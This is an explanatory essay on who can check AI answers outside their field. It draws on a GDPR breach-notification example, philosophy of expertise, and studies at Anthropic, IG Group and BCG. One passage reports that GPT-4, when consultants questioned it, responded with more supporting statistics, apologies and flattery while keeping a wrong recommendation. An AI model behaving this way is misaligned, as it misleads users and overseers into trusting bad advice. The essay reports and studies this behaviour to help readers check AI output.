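# Who can check AI answers in specialised work: experts, non-experts and review rules

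## Plausible answers, correct answers and who can tell them apart

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in nearly every specialised field, and many of the people who ask have no training in that field. A marketing manager might ask about data protection law, or a lawyer might ask for a database script. Each gets clear prose within seconds and then has to decide whether to act on it. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

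An answer's plausibility is how right it seems to its reader, who judges it by its wording, structure, confidence of tone and fit with what they already believe. The same answer can therefore look sound to a beginner and absurd to a specialist. An answer is correct if it is true or, for a design or a piece of code, if the thing does what it has to do, regardless of who reads it. Even so, most answers contain some checkable claims, which are statements that a non-expert can test directly, for example by opening a cited source or running a test.

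Two rates describe how well someone reviews answers. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers the reviewer rejects. If a reviewer reads 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 8 of the correct ones, the catch rate is 75% (15 of 20) and the false alarm rate is 10% (8 of 80). Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects every answer has a perfect catch rate but is useless, and one who approves every answer is right 80 times in 100 but catches no errors. If wrong answers sound as good as correct ones, a reviewer who rejects whatever sounds unconvincing will do no better than chance, because they will reject about the same share of both.

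A domain expert here means a person who can do the work without AI and knows how it usually goes wrong. A non-expert is anyone working outside their own field, however skilled they are inside it. An example from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's *Experts* shows why the definition includes "without AI". Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, answers any question Max asks. Max can therefore produce far more true mathematical statements on demand than most people can, but he is not a mathematician because he can do none of the work himself. Someone with a very good chatbot is in Max's position, except that the chatbot is less reliable than Andrew.

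### Seventy-two hours, but to tell whom?

In a made-up case, a manager at a European firm learns that an intruder has copied part of the customer database and asks a chatbot how long the firm has to report it. The chatbot answers that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives the firm 72 hours to notify the people affected.

The GDPR in fact has two separate duties, in neighbouring articles:

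| | Article 33 | Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm must tell | The supervisory authority, meaning the data protection regulator | The people whose data the breach concerns |
| When the duty applies | Always, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms | When the breach is likely to result in a high risk to those rights and freedoms |
| How fast | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | Without undue delay, with no number of hours |

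The wrong answer takes its deadline from Article 33 and its recipient from Article 34. A firm that follows it may never notify the regulator, which can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. It may also write to thousands of customers about a trivial breach, or wait until the third day to warn people whose passwords a stranger already has. Article 34 requires firms to warn them "without undue delay", which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that issues EU-wide guidance on the law, interprets as "as soon as possible" in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023).

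Nearly everything in the answer makes it look correct. It cites the right law and a real number from that law, which the manager may well have heard before. She asked "how long", so a figure in hours is the kind of reply she expected. She was probably already worrying about the customers, so a sentence about notifying them doesn't seem out of place. If she searches the web for the GDPR and 72 hours, she will find the figure everywhere, sometimes with the same mistake. An article from about 2021 by CookieLawInfo, a site promoting a cookie-consent product, says firms "must notify a SA and data subjects within 72 hours" (SA is the supervisory authority). Further down, the same article describes a breach where the firm only has to tell the authority. A patient reader could spot the contradiction, but someone who only wanted to confirm the number probably wouldn't.

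The manager can catch the error by opening *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* and seeing that it doesn't mention 72 hours. This takes a couple of minutes and no legal training. It tests the link between the number and the recipient, which is the part of the answer that is wrong, whereas the web search tested only the number. Reading the article also helps her find what the answer left out. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement, because the reader has to know what should have been there. *You can't evaluate what you don't understand*, by a software engineer who writes as ssikira, makes the same point about code, where the worst bugs tend to be missing safeguards. Here the manager is lucky, because the second paragraph of Article 34 refers back to Article 33, which covers notifying the regulator.

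Legal texts change, so she needs the version in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the regulator to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches likely to result in a high risk, as LexBlog (2025) reported. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It also sets the deadline at 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed a position, as Lexie White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and in early November the legal deadline was still 72 hours. A manager who reads "96 hours" in a genuine news report and plans around it would be using the wrong deadline.

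Reading Article 34 tells her what the duties are, but deciding whether they apply to this breach takes different experts. A privacy lawyer can judge whether the risk counts as high. Suppose the breach had been a stolen laptop. The EDPB accepts that a firm need not report the loss of a securely encrypted device if the key is safe and another copy of the data exists, but it warns that some devices encrypt their contents when switched off and not on stand-by. Whether the laptop was on stand-by is a question for a security engineer, and the privacy lawyer is a non-expert on it. Whether a backup exists is a local fact, meaning one about a particular organisation's systems, contracts or duties that general expertise does not supply. Even a professor of data protection law would have to ask the person who runs the backups.

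### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The manager could settle the 72-hour question herself because the text is public and readable, but she has to rely on someone else for the rest. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two apparent experts to trust when they disagree. His novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such a person's trust in experts "blind". Goldman thought the novice could sometimes do better, and listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

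The list relies on a distinction between esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, and exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can find out. A statement can move from one group to the other. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer could assess it in 2000, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day.

All five sources get weaker when the apparent expert is a chatbot, though not for the same reason.

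A novice can seldom follow an expert's reasoning from premises to conclusion, because most of the premises are esoteric. Goldman argues that the novice can still watch experts debate, and if one answers every objection and the other cannot, that is some sign of who knows more. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. A chatbot can also produce them easily, and can write both a defence of the 72-hour answer and the case against it. Unlike Goldman's novice, the manager usually has no second expert to challenge the evidence she is given. She can still look up checkable claims in the chatbot's argument, such as an article number or a quotation, so these remain useful.

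Asking a second chatbot seems the natural remedy, and here Goldman's treatment of agreement is exact. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second source each asserting it. The weight of the two assertions together is a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable they are if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}$$

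The last fraction measures the evidence that the second source adds. If *Y* repeats *X* just as often when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right, the fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, where even a thousand followers who agree add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

In an invented example, a chatbot makes a claim of this kind 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, so hearing the claim triples the odds that it is true. A reader who started at even odds should now be 75% confident. If a second chatbot, equally good and with independent errors, makes the same claim, the odds triple again and her confidence should rise to 90%. But if the second chatbot repeats the first's true claims 95% of the time and its false ones 80% of the time, its agreement should raise her confidence only to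 about 78%. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they may well share errors, particularly errors as common in print as the one about 72 hours. The reader can't easily tell whether the chatbots' errors are independent, so she does better to give the second one a different route to the answer. Goldman allowed that a source can add weight by critically examining another's reasons, and asking a chatbot to find and quote the sentence in Article 34 that contains the deadline is closer to that than asking whether it agrees.

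Credentials carry over to AI least well. A degree or professional licence shows a novice that people who know the field have examined the holder and found them competent in its methods. The nearest thing a model has is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Those questions don't include the manager's, since no public benchmark covers the state of her firm's backups. A score of 95 out of 100 on legal questions is a reason for some general trust in the model, but it can't show whether today's answer is wrong.

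On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use this kind of information without understanding oncology. A chatbot earns no fee for giving one answer over another, but its developer has an interest in answers that customers like, which matters when a user asks, say, whether to buy more of the developer's services. Considering interests doesn't help a user catch the 72-hour mistake, because nobody profits from it.

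That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. People who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can see that it runs again after a mechanic's visit. If this happens repeatedly, they have good reason to think the mechanic knows something they don't, even if they can't say what. Similarly, a non-programmer can see that a chatbot's spreadsheet formula gives the right total on a case worked out by hand. The record has to be for the same kind of task and the same model, since developers replace their models often. The results also have to become visible. A firm that wrongly decides, on a chatbot's advice, not to notify the regulator may hear nothing for years and so count the advice as a success.

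### Does it take an expert to use the list?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's criteria are good but denies that novices can use them as Goldman hoped. One criterion is performance in debate. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a real climate scientist who debates poorly, and only someone who knows the subject can see that the smooth rebuttals are empty. Another criterion is the number of experts on each side, which matters only if their opinions are independent enough. Scientists depend heavily on one another. For example, biologists take evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work. How much dependence is healthy differs between fields, and only an insider can judge it. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have to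 new sources. This works if they trusted the right people to begin with, but not if they are lost or already on the wrong side.

Track records are the best reply to this. Someone in Santa Fe in 2130 can look up and see that the prediction came true without knowing any astronomy or already trusting astronomers. Goldman argues that experts who have proved themselves can then train and vouch for others, so a novice who has verified a few experts can reasonably rely on many more. ssikira makes a similar argument about AI. People trust compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, without reading their output. ssikira asks why people shouldn't trust AI in the same way if it wrote correct and secure code 97% of the time.

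His own answer is that somebody has to establish the 97%, and that for security or contracts it must be an expert, because the failures go unnoticed. That seems right, and it limits the reply. Non-experts can keep the score themselves when anyone can see the outcome, and Levy's objection then loses its force. But when the outcome stays hidden, the score is itself an expert judgement, which non-experts have to trust. This can still be a good arrangement. A firm's privacy lawyer can spend some time grading a sample of a chatbot's answers. Managers can then rely on that record for the sort of question they ask, though they are still trusting the lawyer's judgement.

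### Why good writing used to count for more

Most readers don't apply this analysis. They notice whether a text is well written, which used to be a fairly sensible habit. Fifteen years ago, someone who produced four orderly pages on breach notification, with the right terms in the right places, had almost certainly spent hours with the law or paid someone who had. A person who knew the subject could write those pages in an afternoon, while a person who didn't would first have had to learn a good deal of it. A well-written memo was therefore evidence of knowledge, because people who knew the subject were more likely to produce one than people who didn't.

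An expert's manner was never strong evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who observed that it is least trustworthy where people are paid well to sound expert, as they were in the days of the sophists and still are in adversarial courts. AI now lets people sound expert with almost no effort. Someone who has not read Article 34 can produce the same four-page request in the same few minutes as someone who has, and a colleague cannot tell from the prose which of them wrote it.

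ssikira adds an explanation from psychology, drawing on the work of Dan Sperber and colleagues. In conversation people do not first establish that a speaker is reliable. They accept what they hear unless something sets off doubt, such as hesitation or inconsistency, and a chatbot's prose has few of these triggers even when its content is wrong. He infers that a non-expert's feeling that an answer "looks good" carries no information at all. That goes too far as a general rule, since a non-expert can still catch an answer that contradicts itself or cites a page that does not exist, and how often lay readers succeed is something researchers have measured with health questions. But it fits the manager's case closely. Her chatbot's sentence about 72 hours was short, confident and grammatical, and it would have been all of those things with the regulator in it.

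## How people use AI for work outside their speciality: Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how its own engineers and researchers use it, including for work they have no training in (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude, taken from two periods six months apart.

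On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise have gone undone. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean not checking the work at all, while others may have taken it to include a light check at the end.

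The respondents were expert users describing their own employer's product, and they did not answer anonymously. About half responded to open posts on internal message channels, where keen users are most likely to reply, and they gave the previous year's figures from memory. These limitations make the favourable numbers less reliable. The complaints are a bit more credible because employees have little reason to invent faults in their company's product, though Anthropic's staff may also worry more than most people about supervising AI.

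### Back-end engineers who build interfaces

One engineer who works on back-end code, the part of a program users never see, built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude. When the company's designers asked, "wait, you did this?", the engineer replied that Claude had. Researchers used Claude to make their own data visualisations. Another engineer now works on interfaces and transactional databases, "where previously I would've been scared to touch stuff". In the transcripts, non-technical staff used Claude Code mostly for debugging (51.5% of their use), such as fixing network faults or problems with Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code.

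Knowledge distance, meaning how far a person's own field is from the field of the task, varies a lot among these cases. A back-end engineer who builds an interface can still read the code. An office worker with a network fault may not understand the repair at all but, like the owner of Goldman's air-conditioning system, can see that the connection works again. The database is the most worrying example, even though the engineer is a programmer, because a short knowledge distance doesn't help much if the failure stays hidden. A transactional database has to keep records consistent when two people change them at once or when an operation fails halfway, and a faulty design can work perfectly every time one person tries it.

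Anthropic did not measure the quality of any of this work, whereas an experiment at the trading firm IG Group measured the quality of work people did outside their own occupation.

### Delegating what is cheap to check

The interviewees gave Claude tasks that were boring, self-contained or unimportant, such as throwaway research code. They mostly did strategy and design themselves, along with anything that depended on knowing the organisation. One engineer said the biggest obstacle was the knowledge of their team's code that they had and Claude lacked.

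Staff repeatedly mentioned ease of checking. One person found Claude amazing for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This is a sensible rule for an expert, who saves time by delegating a database query that would take half an hour to write and five minutes to check. But a beginner might need two weeks to learn how to write the query, so almost any check seems quick by comparison, even one that only shows that the query runs. The beginner also has to ask whether the check would reveal a wrong result.

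Another interviewee delegated work they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness", that is, judge by whether it looks plausible. This can work well for an engineer who has seen hundreds of similar programs fail, because what looks right to them is usually close to right. In an unfamiliar field, the same engineer can judge only by the wording and general shape of the answer. Some staff used Claude where they had "low context" and thought the task was simple, but it can take some knowledge of a field to tell which of its tasks are simple.

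Some engineers used Claude only for work they knew well, so that they would fully understand what it produced. Another started with unfamiliar work and compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for routes they didn't know. They had asked Claude for SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not for Python, which they did. They now use both Claude and Google Maps for nearly everything. But a bad query can be harder to notice than a bad route, because it can run without an error and still return the wrong rows.

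A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. It took experience to see the problem, and a clumsier proposal would probably have worried a non-expert more.

The transcripts suggest that staff were giving Claude more autonomy. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, and the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic estimated that the tasks also got harder. These counts cover only what happened during a session, so they don't measure how carefully anyone read the result afterwards.

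### Losing the skills that supervision needs

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by leaving the coding to Claude. One employee worried less about being unable to work without AI than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about".

Another employee explained how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the whole system works. Because Claude goes straight to the bug, the engineer gets the repair sooner but misses this wider knowledge, which might later help them notice a missing safeguard. A senior engineer said they mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, having learned to program "the hard way". They thought that earlier in their career they would have needed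 to make a deliberate effort to keep learning and not just accept the output. Some staff now do certain tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

Some of the staff didn't mind losing skills. One engineer admitted to getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if needed. Another said that people who talk about getting rusty assume programming will one day return to how it was before Claude. Programmers stopped managing memory by hand when newer languages made it automatic, and most of them have done well without it. This is a good answer to people who miss writing code, but Claude's work still needs review, and the Anthropic staff continued to check most of it themselves.

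Anthropic staff also asked each other fewer questions. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, though they got their answers faster. In a SurveyMonkey (2026) survey run with the broadcaster CNBC, one in four workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. Pride may also stop people from asking. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) describes a survey of 10,417 workers by the firm Use.ai, in which 56% said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something, rising to 71% among those aged 18 to 29. Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, told the magazine that experienced people can see where AI is misleading them and newcomers may not, which would mean that the workers most reluctant to ask for a colleague's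 opinion are also those who most need it.

### "You cannot review it"

Few workplaces have as many programmers to consult as Anthropic. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, in trades from law to fashion. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, interviewed them between July and October 2023, so the workers were using early tools. All of them used generative AI regularly, but none worked for a company that made it.

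A partner in a contracting and supplies firm used AI to help write a joint proposal in an area where they had "no deep experience or understanding". The partner believed their contribution went "far far beyond" that of many people with experience in the area. Abdulhamid and colleagues call the case ambiguous, because an interview can't establish whether the contribution was sound or merely well phrased. The partner was also poorly placed to judge this.

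A lead trainer in Nigeria's power sector gave the opposite advice. Outside your own area, the trainer said, "you cannot review it, you cannot check", so you risk passing on false information. The trainer did use AI at work, for example to write 25 exam questions with answers, which someone who teaches the subject can correct.

Participants checked answers in different ways. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the replies, which helps only to the extent that the tools make different mistakes. A lawyer who challenged an answer got a different version and had to decide which to believe. A sales manager clicked on the sources an AI tool had cited and kept getting error pages, even though the answer seemed right. Anyone can check links this way, but a dead link shows only that the reference is bad. The manager still had to find real sources to defend the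 claim.

The most solid routine for checking AI answers was at a Kenyan law firm. Its librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed a law, and a partner told the lawyers to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes. This worked without anyone judging how convincing the AI's answer was, but it relied on lawyers who could read a statute and a librarian who knew where to find the current one. A two-person supplies business is unlikely to have either.

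### Novices and experts with the same assistant

Differences between experts and other users are easier to see when everyone has the same questions and the same assistant. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a customer-data platform two sets of eight questions from its certification exams. Participants had ten minutes for each set and could use an AI assistant, which adapted its replies to their level of expertise for one set. The analysis covers only 13 people: five novices, four intermediate users and four experts. The researchers excluded three more experts because they answered everything without the assistant.

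Novices and intermediate users used the assistant mainly to learn about things they were unsure of. Experts used it mostly as a "sanity check" on what they already thought, and were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements, which novices often failed to do. An expert who has an answer in mind before asking will notice when the assistant's answer differs and can then work out which is wrong, while a novice has no answer to compare.

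On questions where people consulted the ordinary version of the assistant, novices scored 49% on average, intermediate users 56% and experts 68%. With the adapted version, they scored 56%, 51% and 74%. One of the researchers had already removed every question they could not answer correctly with the assistant's help, so it was possible to answer the remaining questions correctly using the assistant. Still, the experts knew more to begin with, and groups of four or five are too small for firm conclusions. The observation about ignoring errors is also qualitative, with no figures for how often people caught them.

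The novices also had trouble writing queries. They sent more than the experts (an average of 17.6 each, compared with 10.3) and often copied the exam question almost word for word, despite instructions not to. This made their queries longer and more full of jargon than the experts' queries, and an AI model rated the novices as the more expert group based on the queries.

### Seventeen expected, thirteen correct

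People who use AI also have to judge how well they have done with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, which require no legal knowledge. They had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

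| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, in an earlier study | 9.45 |
| People with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 |
| What people with ChatGPT thought they had scored | 16.50 |
| What they thought ChatGPT would have scored alone | 17.74 |

ChatGPT helped, but people overestimated their own scores by about three and a half points. They overestimated ChatGPT by even more, and much of their confidence in themselves may therefore have been confidence in the assistant. Those with more technical knowledge of AI tended to judge their own scores less accurately, though the correlation was small (0.21).

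For someone deciding what to double-check, the confidence ratings of single answers matter more than the total. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. On average, there was a 62% chance that a participant felt surer of one of their right answers than of one of their wrong ones, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. If someone with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones rechecks the seven they feel least sure about, those seven will include about 3.2 errors on average, compared with about 2.5 if they pick seven at random. This assumes that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers.

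A second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI and offered a bonus for estimating scores accurately. The people with AI still overestimated their scores (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). One likely reason is that they did little checking. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often pasted the question in and accepted the reply.

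GPT-4o dates from 2024. A stronger model would bring people's real scores closer to their estimates, but it might not make the remaining errors easier to spot. The participants were also online volunteers with little at stake, and a lawyer about to file a document might take more care.

### How many workers say they check

In the most recent survey, 35% of just over 1,000 employed adults in the United States said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, ran the survey, which Trade and Industry Development reported in *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). A much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, finished in January 2025, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont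 trust*, reported that most employees in that survey admitted to not fact-checking AI results before using them at work. The gap between the two surveys may come partly from their wording, since a person who usually reviews AI output may well have sometimes used it without checking the facts.

People tend to give survey answers that make them look careful, so the true share who skip the check could be higher. A bigger problem is that "review" can mean anything from fixing the tone of an email to recalculating every figure in it. A manager who searched the web for the 72-hour deadline and found it everywhere could truthfully say in a survey that she always checks. Workers also can't report the errors they missed. To measure how often they catch errors, someone would have to give them answers known to be wrong and count how many they reject.

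## The IG Group experiment: doing another occupation's work with AI

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do work outside their own field. The 78 participants, all employees of the British trading firm IG Group, each produced an investing article like those on the company's website. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people catch them, but it does show what people do with AI output when working outside their own job.

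Twelve of the employees were web analysts, who write these articles regularly. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who do related work but don't normally write articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists. Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tool.

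Graders scored the results from 1 to 5. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), the graders were IG executives. But Rand (2026) writes in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* that the researchers evaluated the articles for clarity and competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research.

| Average score | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
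|---|---|---|---|
| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

AI improved the technology specialists' plans by about a point, which put the specialists ahead of web analysts working without it. It made only a trivial difference to their articles. Harvard Business Review gives their writing scores as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI.

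Across all participants, AI cut average planning time from about 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technology specialists saved as much time as everyone else, they wrote equally good articles in about a quarter of the time, which a firm might be happy with for a page that few people read.

### Cutting the "marketing spin"

The researchers interviewed participants to find out why the technology specialists fell behind. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, described the answers in a magazine article, *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026). The technology specialists treated the article they were writing like technical documentation. They took out "marketing spin", cut the text below the best length for search engines and deleted calls to action, such as invitations to open an account. One data scientist removed large parts of the AI's text because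 he preferred articles that were "clear and direct". Another didn't fully understand the tool's suggestions and "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

These cuts were false alarms. The technology specialists removed good material because they didn't know what it was for and applied a standard that works well in their own field. The same thing could easily happen with a legal text. Suppose a chatbot correctly drafts a policy that tells staff to notify the regulator "without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours". A manager shortens this to "within 72 hours" to make it easier to read. The policy now allows staff to wait until the third day even when they could notify the regulator sooner.

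Harmful editing may not explain the whole gap. Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about work, that people outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model", meaning that they can't improve on its output. Specialists who pasted in the AI's text can't also have made it worse, so perhaps some pasted it and others edited it badly. Grading the AI's unedited draft would help settle this. If the draft deserved 3.9, the technology specialists made it worse. If it deserved 3.4, they did no harm on average, and the marketing specialists got their higher score by improving it.

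### Knowledge distance

The researchers explain the gap by the knowledge distance between people's own occupations and the task, which doesn't depend on talent or seniority. Rand compares it to music, where someone who plays one woodwind instrument can pick up another fairly easily but would struggle with a string instrument. The "GenAI wall" in the paper's title is the point at which AI can no longer do much to close the gap between outsiders and insiders. The experiment compared only three occupations, so it can't show where that point lies between marketing and software development.

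Distance also matters more for some tasks than for others. Without AI, the marketing specialists planned no better than the technology specialists, even though their work was much closer to the task. The researchers think this is because a plan follows a template, and almost anyone can judge whether a list of headings looks reasonable. Writing takes many small decisions about tone and emphasis, which depend on experience. One participant compared planning to imagining a marathon and writing to running it.

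The marketing specialists in the study didn't normally write articles, but they knew what good content looked like, according to Olga Pirog, IG's former head of data and AI transformation. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can sometimes review work well even if they couldn't do it as well unaided. Pirog thinks training should now teach people what makes writing good rather than how to write it. Teaching people to judge code may be harder, because a reviewer has to imagine what the program will do with inputs nobody has tried.

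One experiment seems to contradict the idea of knowledge distance. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Prior knowledge did not predict who gained most from AI, but skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying its output did. The technology specialists at IG found filtering and verifying difficult, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. The tasks also differed, as Anand's participants were studying the subject, whereas the IG employees had to produce an article.

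People may also value AI most where they are least able to check it. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports that 80% of participants were highly confident in their main research field but only 27% in their second, where they found AI most helpful. A specialist in operations management got "not much new information" from AI about her own subject, but felt it was educating her about labour economics.

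### 758 consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Working in one's own field doesn't guarantee safety either. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who did tasks much like their normal work. The 2023 experiment used the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations out of date.

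About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe and planned its launch. The researchers had picked this task because GPT-4 was good at it. Graders rated the work of consultants who used AI about 30% higher than the work of those without it.

The other 373 had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but they also had notes from interviews with company insiders, and details in those notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would miss those details without a lot of human guidance.

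| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus guidance on prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The scores for coherence came from other BCG consultants and business students, who didn't know which brand was correct. They gave the highest marks to the group that was wrong most often. Even among the wrong recommendations, those written with AI scored roughly one and a half points higher than those written without it. An executive who read these recommendations without working through the case might well have found the worse advice more convincing.

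Many of the consultants followed GPT-4 when they could have read the interview notes more carefully. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge the tool's output. The guidance on prompting may have made people trust the tool more, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

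Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's advice on a case about clothing brands. When they asked for justification, the replies contained more statistics supporting the same recommendation. When they pushed harder, the replies contained apologies and flattery, but the recommendation didn't change. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which here would have meant going back to the interview notes.

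The consultants accepted output they should have changed. Some technology specialists at IG made the opposite mistake, changing output they should have accepted. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and points out that in the harmful cases, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In one of these studies, small-business owners in Kenya received open-ended advice from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the stronger performers benefited, while the weaker ones tended to do worse. By contrast, a customer-support assistant helped novices most. It drew on the conversations of successful agents, so much of the selection had taken place before the novices saw any advice.

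### Twelve web analysts and one kind of article

The IG groups were small. If half the web analysts used AI, their average of 3.96 comes from six people, and grading a single article one point lower would have reduced it by 0.17, four times the difference between the web analysts and the marketing specialists. The experiment therefore found no large difference between the two groups, but it can't establish that they wrote equally well. The technology specialists' half-point shortfall is a little better supported because that group was larger and the interviews suggest a cause, but it still comes from one firm.

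Marketing articles are also a poor stand-in for security or law. They have no single correct version, so the graders judged quality by their own standards, whereas reviewers' opinions don't affect whether a firewall rule blocks an intruder. Counting how many readers went on to open an account might have produced a different ranking, and perhaps even shown that the data scientist who liked direct prose was right. Researchers at NYU Stern, New York University's business school, found that ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts.

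Security could be easier or harder for non-experts than marketing. A test can sometimes show them that a security rule works, while no test can show that an article's tone is right. But if they don't know which attack to test for, they may never notice that the rule fails. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers and networks running, said that AI helped them attempt more advanced tasks. One thought AI might complete "60 to 70%" of a task but that the remaining "tweaking" took expertise. The technology specialists at IG also did this kind of tweaking.

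### Would a better model close the gap?

Both experiments used models that are now old. A current model would very probably find the clue in the interview notes, and a consultant who copied its answer would then be right. Candelon and Bojinov also expect the wall to move as models improve.

A better model lets non-experts produce better work by leaving its output alone. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, people using GPT-4 in 2023 already did best on tasks that suited it when they didn't try to improve what it wrote. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that human editors made an average of 300 edits per abstract without improving its overall quality, although they improved the weakest passages.

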